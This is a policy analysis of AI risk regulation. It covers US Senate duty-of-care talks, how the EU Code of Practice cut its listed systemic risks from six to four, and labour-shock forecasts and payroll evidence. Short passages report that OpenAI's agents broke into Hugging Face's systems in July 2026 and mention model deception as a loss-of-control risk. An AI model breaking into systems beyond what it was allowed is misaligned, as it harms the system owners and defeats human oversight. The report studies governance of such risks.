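Senators were discussing a different approach in September 2026. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes negotiations over a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have to provide it, and the government would not first need to show that a disaster was imminent.

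Courts already apply duties of care to doctors, drivers and manufacturers. They commonly weigh how likely and how serious a harm is against the cost of preventing it, so 49 deaths count for almost as much as 51, which avoids the worst feature of a fixed threshold. But this approach also makes outcomes harder to predict, and it gives whoever decides what is "reasonable" much of the power that critics do not want Anthropic to have. If the duty covers only catastrophic risks, as the headline suggests, senators will still have to define them, and the definition could again exclude the lost wages and the wrongly ended benefits. SB 1047 combined the two methods by imposing a duty of reasonable care that applied only to its listed harms.

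*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced their FRONTIER Act in July. Safety advocates generally prefer it to Anthropic's draft because it sets standards for the outside evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that they would then compete to offer companies the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. But the FRONTIER Act would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The June version would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

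None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and neither had the Sanders and Casar bill, which bans listed traits and so needs no death threshold. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

For now, the Californian definition is the nearest thing to a national standard. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law should not become one, because the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The review covers what counts as a frontier model and which companies count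 as frontier developers, but not the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe.

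## The EU Code of Practice: how six listed risks became four

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, but it doesn't define those risks by a number of deaths or a sum of money. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that the Act also gives little detail about what companies have to do in practice, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice with the details. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and the rest have to persuade regulators in some other way.

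The Code lists risks that a company must assess, whatever it thinks of them. The first draft listed six, and the final version of July 2025 lists four: CBRN attacks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination, and several of the Act's negotiators protested when the drafters removed it.

### How the Act defines a systemic risk

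Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that makes a model to the businesses that build products on it.

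A separate rule determines which models are covered. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has very many users. Much of the later argument was about whether companies must assess every large-scale harm a covered model might do, or only those that also pass the capability test.

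Recital 110 gives examples. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not bind anyone by themselves.) It mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists dangers that international bodies had already identified:

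- deliberate misuse, and problems in controlling a model
- CBRN weapons and offensive cyber capabilities
- interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and breaches of privacy
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or community

*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces the recital almost entirely to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of voluntary commitments that the G7 countries published in October 2023. Laura Caroli helped to write the Act as a European Parliament staff member, so this is better evidence than a resemblance between two lists. At least one phrase in the recital, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", matches a different text, the Bletchley Declaration, which uses it to describe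 loss of control. The usual threat scenarios, along with discrimination, had therefore entered EU law through diplomatic documents before work on the Code of Practice began.

### The list in four texts

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that companies had to treat as systemic. Five weeks later, their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), the nine experts responsible for the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, cut the list to four. They kept those four in the final version of the chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

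| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
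| Manipulation | Listed, with disinformation | Listed, with election interference | Listed, limited to changing people's decisions | Listed, covering behaviour and beliefs |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed, if illegal | For "potential consideration" | Company must consider it |
| Privacy | Company may add it | Company must consider it | For "potential consideration" | Company must consider it |
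| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Company must consider them | For "potential consideration" | Company must consider them |
| Economic harm | Company may add it | Company must consider it | Financial stability only, for "potential consideration" | Company must consider it |
| Public mental health | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Company must consider it |

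The drafters removed only one of the six risks, discrimination. A small part of it survived under manipulation, which still covers exploiting people because of protected characteristics such as ethnicity or disability. They merged automated AI research into loss of control, where it remains, reasoning that models that speed up AI development could lead to systems nobody had prepared for.

The four risks that stayed also changed. In the first draft, manipulation included a loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which are slow harms to a whole society. The third draft limited it to cases where a model causes people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and where this does significant harm on a large scale. This definition is easier to test because an experimenter can count changed decisions. The final version is somewhat wider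 and mentions democratic processes again.

The lower rows of the table show that the drafters wavered over how companies should treat the second group of risks. At first companies "may" identify these risks, then they "commit to considering" them, then the risks are listed in an appendix as possibilities, and finally companies must draw on them. None of the lists mentions job loss, though "economic security" could be stretched to include it.

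### Criteria that favour what companies already test

The second draft is the only one that gives the practical considerations the drafters had used to choose the risks. Some came from the Act's definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it happens quickly, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people do a lot of damage. The other three were that the main international frameworks should recognise the risk, that the companies that make models should be able to assess it, and that there should be an "established practice", meaning that existing work has shown how to assess at least part of it.

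Biological weapons easily meet the last criterion. By December 2024, RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic had each run an uplift trial. The trials found little or no effect, but a risk of any size can meet the criterion as long as somebody can assess it. A harm with thousands of documented victims therefore fails the criterion if no one has devised a test for it.

The criterion that a risk be "assessable at the level of model providers" excludes more risks. A developer cannot measure the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, or a fall in wages across an economy, by examining its own model, so these harms could not have met the criterion in any draft, however likely or severe they were.

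Companies had largely decided for themselves what to test in 2023 and 2024, so the criteria gave their choices some weight in a public rule. If a company had spent two years on biological tests and none on privacy, its biological tests would count as established practice. The drafters also allowed work by scientists and "other entities" to count, which weakens this objection. It is also reasonable not to require an assessment that nobody knows how to carry out, because such a requirement would lead companies to produce uninformative paperwork.

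The criteria do not explain why discrimination came off the list, though. Researchers had been publishing tests for bias in language models for years, and the Hiroshima Code mentions it. A developer can check whether its model rates two loan applications differently when only the applicant's name changes, even if it cannot see how a bank uses the rating. Discrimination was on the second draft's list, so the drafters evidently thought it met their criteria. In the third draft, they deleted the practical criteria, saying these might change and could depend on a company's circumstances, and removed discrimination from the list. By then they were relying on the first condition in the Act's definition.

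The second draft had made discrimination easy to challenge under that condition by describing the risk as coming from "model propensities", or tendencies in how a model behaves, whereas the Act's definition refers to capabilities. Loss of control also depends on propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, but that tendency becomes dangerous only when a model has considerable ability, while even a very weak model can discriminate.

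### Who wrote the Code and who commented

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs. According to the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it selected them for expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, introduces them. Matthias Samwald, an Austrian professor, works on evaluating AI models. Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the British AI Safety Institute, and Alexander Zacherl joined it early. Markus Anderljung came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Daniel Privitera had worked on AI risk management in Germany.

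Anderljung was also the first-named author of the July 2023 white paper on frontier AI, whose four dangers resemble the Code's. The resemblance is weak evidence that he brought the list with him, because he was a vice-chair of the working group on governance, and a different group led the work on identifying risks. All four of the paper's dangers, including disinformation, were also in Recital 110 in some form before his appointment. The nine also included Anka Reuel, a co-author of the 2024 review that found the evidence on AI and biological weapons too thin, and Marietje Schaake, who had led the Bletchley session on AI's effects on society. As might be expected for a chapter about advanced models, the group leaned towards people who study such models and how to test them, but its members did not all share one view of catastrophe.

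Many more people could comment. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society joined the working groups. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336. Participants had two weeks to respond to the first draft, which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates to 14 November 2024. The second appeared on 19 December, according to the European Commission, and comments were due by 15 January. They had 19 days for the third. A company with a legal department could meet these short deadlines more easily than a charity with one person working on AI.

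The chairs also held separate workshops for providers, the companies that make the models, because these companies would have to carry out the measures and knew which ones were feasible. But the workshops also let providers discuss the text directly with its drafters, which most other participants could not do. Civil-society participants had at least one workshop of their own, in late March 2025. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that someone there spoke of needing to reduce the requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules prevented them from naming the speaker, so the remark is weak evidence of why the list changed.

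The submission counts don't settle the question either. In their notes on the third draft, the chairs repeatedly attribute changes to "stakeholder feedback", usually without naming the stakeholders. They report that feedback led them to restore the name "loss of control". In their note on the four listed risks, they give legal and practical reasons for removing the others and don't mention a request from any company.

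### Two objections to the first draft

Critics had complained about the balance of the list while discrimination was still on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, wrote in its response to the first draft that the drafters had given too little attention to proven current risks to fundamental rights and too much to "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face's comment on the draft, *EU AI Act*, warned that risks with better evidence would probably get too few resources.

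That was a fair description of the evidence on loss of control in late 2024, but it has been out of date since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

Hugging Face also feared that the Code would handle the better-evidenced risks badly if it addressed them only at the level of the model, without regard to context. Whether a biased model does harm depends greatly on its use, such as writing advertisements or deciding who gets a mortgage. This point partly supports what the chairs did later, because someone who accepts it could think discrimination more urgent than loss of control and still prefer to regulate it outside the Code.

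### The chairs' reasons for removing discrimination

In the third draft, the chairs gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they considered some of the removed risks serious but "better addressed" by other rules. They named the Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which regulates dominant technology companies).

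The chairs gave a third reason in an explainer published alongside the draft. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quotes their explanation that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". The draft no longer included the practical criteria, but the chairs were evidently still considering existing company practice.

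Under the third draft, a company "shall" also select any other systemic risk that it can reasonably foresee, provided that the risk is specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. Opponents described these remaining risks as optional, which was close to the truth but overlooked this conditional obligation. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues support their reading with a note in which the chairs made "systemic risk tiers" optional for unlisted risks, but tiers are the levels at which a company must act, and a company could assess a risk without them. However, the chairs also wrote of additional risks that providers "may choose to assess", and a company that wanted to ignore discrimination would have found plenty in the draft to support its position.

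The Act's negotiators replied in a letter to Virkkunen that became public on 25 March 2025. They came from several parties and included a representative of the Spanish presidency, which had led the talks for the member states. According to the joint letter from civil society, they argued that systemic risks are inherently significant because of their reach or foreseeable effects, and need not be narrowed further by severity. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues take the negotiators' letter to mean that such risks can result simply from the large-scale adoption of a model.

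CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes the most detailed case. It argues that the chairs had added a second test. A model must first count as one with systemic risk, and then each of its risks must be traceable to what makes it more advanced than others. The second test excludes any harm that an older model could also cause, even if the newer model harms a hundred times as many people. CDT adds that the Act requires companies to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it would be odd if they never had to look for those risks in advance.

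CDT also argues that discrimination passes the chairs' own test. It cites research that found larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against people who speak it. This suggests that a more capable model can carry a greater risk, and that bias is not merely a defect of weak models. But the finding concerns one dialect and one kind of prejudice, so it does not show that discrimination in general grows with capability.

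CDT makes one mistake. It says that the draft omits environmental risks altogether, when the appendix lists them under risks to society.

### Do other laws cover the rest?

CDT finds gaps in each of the laws that the chairs named. The Act's main rules on AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and a company can build a product on a very powerful model without falling into that category. Even for high-risk uses, only public authorities and some private firms have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks that it can reduce through its own design, but it may be unable to reduce a bias that comes from somebody else's model. The third draft also let model companies withhold most details of their training data and bias checks from businesses that build on their models.

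The other three laws were not designed for model developers. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess systemic risks covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers only companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Data-protection law can apply to a model, but regulators decide case by case whether the model contains personal data.

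These gaps are real, but some are narrower than they sound. An employer that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity breaks EU equality law whether or not it uses a language model. But the other laws mostly don't require the model's developer to look for this problem before thousands of employers adopt the model, which was the argument for including discrimination in the Code.

Legislators have since delayed some protections and added another. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes an amending law, the AI Omnibus. The law delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so part of the protection that the chairs pointed to will arrive sixteen months late. It also delays the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual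 abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Code's first draft had left open how to treat that material, and the ban is much stronger than an entry in a voluntary code.

### What the legal text settles

The chairs' first reason has a firm basis in the Act. Article 3(65), which is binding, requires that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot remove that condition. The negotiators' argument about reach and foreseeable effects relies on the article's second condition, but a risk must still meet the first. Their account of what they intended also carries limited legal weight. EU courts interpret a law mainly from its wording, context and purpose, and a letter that some of its negotiators wrote a year after Parliament approved the Act is not part of any of these.

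It is unclear how strict the condition is. It could mean that only the most advanced models pose the risk at all, or that their capabilities make the risk materially worse. The strict reading is hard to reconcile with the chairs' own list, because the third draft counts large-scale fraud as a form of manipulation, and quite ordinary models can write convincing scam messages. The looser reading keeps fraud on the list, but it also includes discrimination wherever there is evidence like the research CDT cites. Recital 110 supports the looser reading, because several of its examples would rarely, if ever, be systemic risks under the strict one.

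The Act's treatment of reach supports the same conclusion. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose training, judging by its maker's statements, fell below the threshold. The Commission could still designate it because it has many users. On a strict reading, a company could then have no duty to assess the harm that comes from a model's wide use, even though the model is covered largely because of that use.

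The other reasons were matters of policy. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, and makes no general exception for those that another law also covers, though a recital makes a partial allowance for models inside very large platforms. The Act did not oblige the chairs to avoid duplication, or to choose a format that companies know so that more of them sign, though both may be sensible. Civil-society groups also had a policy preference. They wanted to put the first responsibility on the developer, but the Act's text does not require discrimination to be on a list of automatic risks.

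The second draft also raised the question of who should define systemic risk. In a note, the AI Office observed that the concept is fundamental and has to mean the same thing for every company, including those that never sign the Code. It suggested that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. The Act says the Code will help to establish a classification of systemic risks, so the experts had a mandate to write one. But the list stayed in the Code, which is voluntary, while the AI Office can apply the definition to every company.

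Based on the legal text alone, the chairs were entitled to apply a capability test, and their critics to insist that companies seriously apply it to rights risks before dismissing them. The final Code comes close to that position.

### What the final Code requires

The final Code calls the four compulsory items "specified systemic risks". Every company that signs the safety chapter must treat them as identified, without first asking whether its model poses them. It must then describe how each could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.

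For everything else there is a wider search, which the company also has to carry out. It works in three steps:

1. The company compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and be systemic. It bases the list on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It also takes account of past incidents and near misses, and of information from the AI Office and its scientific advisers.
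2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic. Those go through the same process of scenarios, tests and estimates as the four.

The Code gives examples of risks that companies "will draw upon" in the first step. They include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, the environment and abuse imagery, as well as two new ones, public mental health and the concentration of power. The drafters made two other additions that answer the critics. They added "reach-dependent" as a contributing factor, for risks that grow as more people use a model. They also added to the list of dangerous capabilities those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which restates the rights argument in the Act's terms.

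Discrimination is back in the process, but it has not regained its former status. The three conditions from Article 3(65) remain essential, and reach is only a contributing factor. A company can put discrimination on its initial list, conclude that older models discriminate just as much, and stop there. With biological weapons, even a company confident that its model is useless to an attacker would have to establish this through the full assessment. The Code's wording also implies that companies will not define tiers for every risk.

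The Code could cover two of the hypothetical cases that fall outside California's definition of catastrophe. If 200 people died in separate incidents linked to chatbots, a company following the Code would have to consider public mental health, because the Code doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. If a biased system wrongly ended benefits for a million people, the developer of the underlying model would have to consider non-discrimination. In both cases the company might still decide that the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities, but it would have to report on its risk assessment to the AI Office, where officials could question the reasoning. The public may see only a summary.

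The chairs had not changed their minds about the definition. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces a statement that all nine issued with the final text. They say they drafted the text for about 5 to 15 companies and worry that hundreds of models will soon pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. Among other remedies, they ask the Commission to state that it will enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If the Commission followed this advice strictly, it could undo much of what the wider search had restored.

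Some people defend limiting the compulsory risks to four on safety grounds. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the chapter gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. A short list concentrates scarce testers on dangers where a single failure could be irreversible, and a regulator can easily tell whether a company has covered it. With twenty compulsory risks, companies might well have tested all of them superficially. The drawback of a short list is that a company can treat covering those four risks as sufficient.

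### What the AI Office can enforce now

The duties on model companies have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. For models released before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

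The European Commission enforces the Act, not the Code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any leading Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that have not signed must still assess systemic risks if their models are covered, and they can dispute the Code's list of four risks. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could tell even a signatory that it had dismissed discrimination too quickly.

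Officials may not have time to review such arguments. The chairs had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. A year later, the office's evaluation unit had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that small will probably start with the four specified risks, because checking that a company has assessed them takes much less judgement than reviewing its reasons for leaving a risk out.

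Officials can miss a risk even when it is listed in the Code. Loss of control had been in every version, and OpenAI was a signatory. Yet Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

### Back into company documents

METR, the group that later investigated the break-in, has published sample safety frameworks for an imaginary developer, which real companies are free to copy. The older sample draws mainly on the Code's third draft, and its summary lists the draft's four compulsory risks under a heading for "known unacceptable risks". The newer sample (METR, 2025) draws mainly on the final Code, and its summary opens with the process for identifying and analysing risks. The change in the Code reached METR's sample within five weeks.

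METR's second source for both samples was its own summary of the policies that companies had already published. The chairs had also looked to those policies when they chose a format companies were using. A developer that adopts the sample today would therefore be drawing on company frameworks both through the public code, which was partly modelled on them, and through METR's summary.

This is not improper, since technical standards often begin as the practices of the better firms, and METR says its samples do not represent its idea of the best framework. But an omission in the original policies can persist when each new document is based on the last. According to the civil-society letter, only one of the company frameworks cited in the chairs' explainer set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Developers had written most of those frameworks for catastrophic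 risks, so the omission was deliberate and, for that purpose, reasonable. It became a problem when the chairs used the same format for a law that also names fundamental rights.

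## Labour shocks: a standard warning outside the catastrophic-risk rules

A labour shock is job loss or wage decline that happens too fast for workers and institutions to adjust. In the pause letter of March 2023, the question of whether machines should take all the jobs appears before any mention of loss of control, and politicians have talked about job loss ever since. But the Bletchley summit left automation to other bodies, California's definition of catastrophe excludes lost wages, and the EU Code lists economic harm only among the risks that a company must consider. Politicians deal with labour shocks in labour bills and tax proposals, and economists measure them after companies release their models.

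### Counting occupations or counting tasks

The best-known estimate came from Oxford in 2013, when the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne calculated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations was fully automatable. They then trained an algorithm to link these judgements to features of the work, such as how much originality or dexterity it demands. They used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, with the same probability for everyone in an occupation.

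Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn answered Frey and Osborne three years later in a paper for the OECD. They used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, and found that people with the same job title often do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but most of the clerks in the survey worked in groups or dealt with people face to face, which machines of the time did badly. By this method, only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

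Both figures describe what machines could technically do. How many people lose their jobs also depends on costs and on whether cheaper work brings in more customers. US employment grew over the following decade, which counts against the headlines about the 47% more than against the estimate itself. Most later research has followed Arntz and colleagues in looking at tasks. However, their low figure depended partly on machines being poor at talking to people, which is much less true of language models.

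### An executive's forecast

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the news outlet Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He published no method for these estimates. He knew what Anthropic's models could do and what its business customers wanted, but running an AI company did not give him special knowledge of how labour markets adjust. The warning could help or hurt Anthropic commercially, since saying that its product can replace staff may attract business customers but also alarm legislators.

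Within six months, a similar forecast had appeared in politics. Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025) quotes Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, as saying that "experts project" unemployment of up to 10–20% in the next five years. Hawley named no source, but the range and the five-year limit match Amodei's. If Amodei was the source, Hawley was attributing one chief executive's forecast to "experts".

### Ninety-seven million jobs, according to GPT-4.1

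*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate's health and labour (HELP) committee, also quotes Amodei, but its headline estimate came from a language model. The estimate was that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior member on the Democratic side, had asked his staff to study what they called "artificial labor".

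News reports that the staff had simply asked ChatGPT were roughly right, but the procedure had more steps. The staff took 15,638 tasks from a federal database that describes 774 occupations and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate each task on a four-step scale, from impossible to automate to fully automatable within ten years. They counted an occupation's core tasks twice as heavily as its supplementary ones, converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced, and multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation. The total was 97 million jobs, or roughly six in ten in the United States. The estimate included 89% of fast-food and counter workers, 64% of accountants and 40% of registered nurses.

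The conversion from tasks to workers is the weakest step. If AI can do half of an accountant's tasks, this method treats half of all accountants as redundant. But a firm might keep all its accountants and take on more clients. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) points out that higher productivity can raise or lower employment, depending partly on how much demand grows. The method also repeats the fault that Arntz and colleagues had found in 2016, by assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks. The staff do not describe any check of the model's ratings against human judgement.

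The staff acknowledged that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and showed one possible future. They were less careful with a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could *expose* the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, which they reported as a possible loss of 300 million jobs. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) mentioned ChatGPT only after the headline and opening sentence.

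Better evidence appeared later in the document, in companies' statements to investors. JPMorgan Chase expected headcount in its operations division to fall by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%. Amazon expected AI to reduce its corporate workforce. Each statement covers only one firm, but it comes from people who decide how many staff to hire.

The staff framed job loss as a contest between workers and owners. They therefore proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay, workers on company boards, easier unionisation and a tax on robots, none of which requires testing AI models.

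### A bill to count the losses

Warner, a Democrat, and Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act a month later, in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report quarterly to the Department of Labor on jobs affected by AI, and the department would publish the results. According to MeriTalk, the reports would cover layoffs, jobs left unfilled, new hiring and retraining. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) reported concern in both parties, even as the Trump administration promoted AI as essential to American competitiveness.

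The two senators could agree on a count without agreeing on how to respond to it, but the count would be difficult. An employer would have to decide whether a post was unfilled "due to AI" or because of high interest rates or weak sales. A company that wants to impress investors may credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while one that fears bad publicity may blame the economy. The count would also miss jobs that firms never created because they used AI instead.

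In June 2026 two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version. *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), from Rep. Steven Horsford's office, describes the same disclosure duty, so the bill does less than the title suggests. Neither version appears to have passed by early December 2026, and both will lapse in January if Congress does nothing.

### A scenario from investors

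On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a market memo from June 2028. In it, capable AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, who now spend less. Unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38% (Fortune, 2026). Loans then go bad, first in private credit and later in mortgages. The preface calls this "a scenario, not a prediction" (reproduced in OODA Loop, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*).

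Share prices fell anyway, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. James van Geelen, who runs Citrini, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote the story. Neither works for a large financial firm, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. The fall shows that investors found the story plausible enough to trade on, or expected others to. It doesn't show that the story was right, and other news may also have contributed to the fall.

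Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, using current economic data. Barro argues in *Good Things Are Good* that a crash caused by too much productivity growth makes little sense. If a firm produces the same output with fewer staff, the money it saves goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices. Total demand falls only if those shareholders and customers spend or invest less of it than the dismissed workers would have, and neither the government nor the central bank makes up the difference. That could happen, especially if the change is fast, but only if economic policy fails as well.

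In Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), Shah calls for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses. An investor worried about consumer spending and a socialist senator worried about billionaires thus both favour a new tax, although the Senate staff's robot tax would fall on the technology rather than the gains from it.

The essay probably affected the debate more than the law. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) noted that people were now discussing mass job loss as a near-term risk rather than a distant dystopia. Amodei had given a similar unemployment range nine months earlier, but Citrini attached it to a date, a share index and a list of companies.

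| Warning | Figure | What it counts | Whose expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US jobs | Jobs in occupations at high risk of automation | Machine-learning researchers, extended by an algorithm |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | 9% of US jobs | Jobs made up mostly of automatable tasks | Economists, using workers' own descriptions |
| Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Jobs lost within one to five years | An AI company's chief executive |
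| Senate minority staff, 2025 | 97 million US jobs | Automatable tasks, converted into jobs | A language model |
| Citrini, 2026 | 10.2% unemployment in 2028 | The outcome of an imagined crisis | Investors |

None of the last three comes from labour economists, who have mostly declined to forecast and have instead looked for evidence of a labour shock in the data.

### What the employment data show

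The most cited evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford use data from ADP, a payroll company, on firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks, and compare what happened across them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

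Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group is 19% smaller than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay barely changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with those tasks.

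The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025 and has widened since. Even so, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in ADP's data, which over-represent big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the diagnosis is flawed and that the pattern is not an early warning of AI's effects. Higher interest rates are the most obvious rival explanation, because they rose at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Replying to such doubts in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and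 Chen (2026) accept that interest rates affect employment overall but not that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The August data strengthen this reply, since the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

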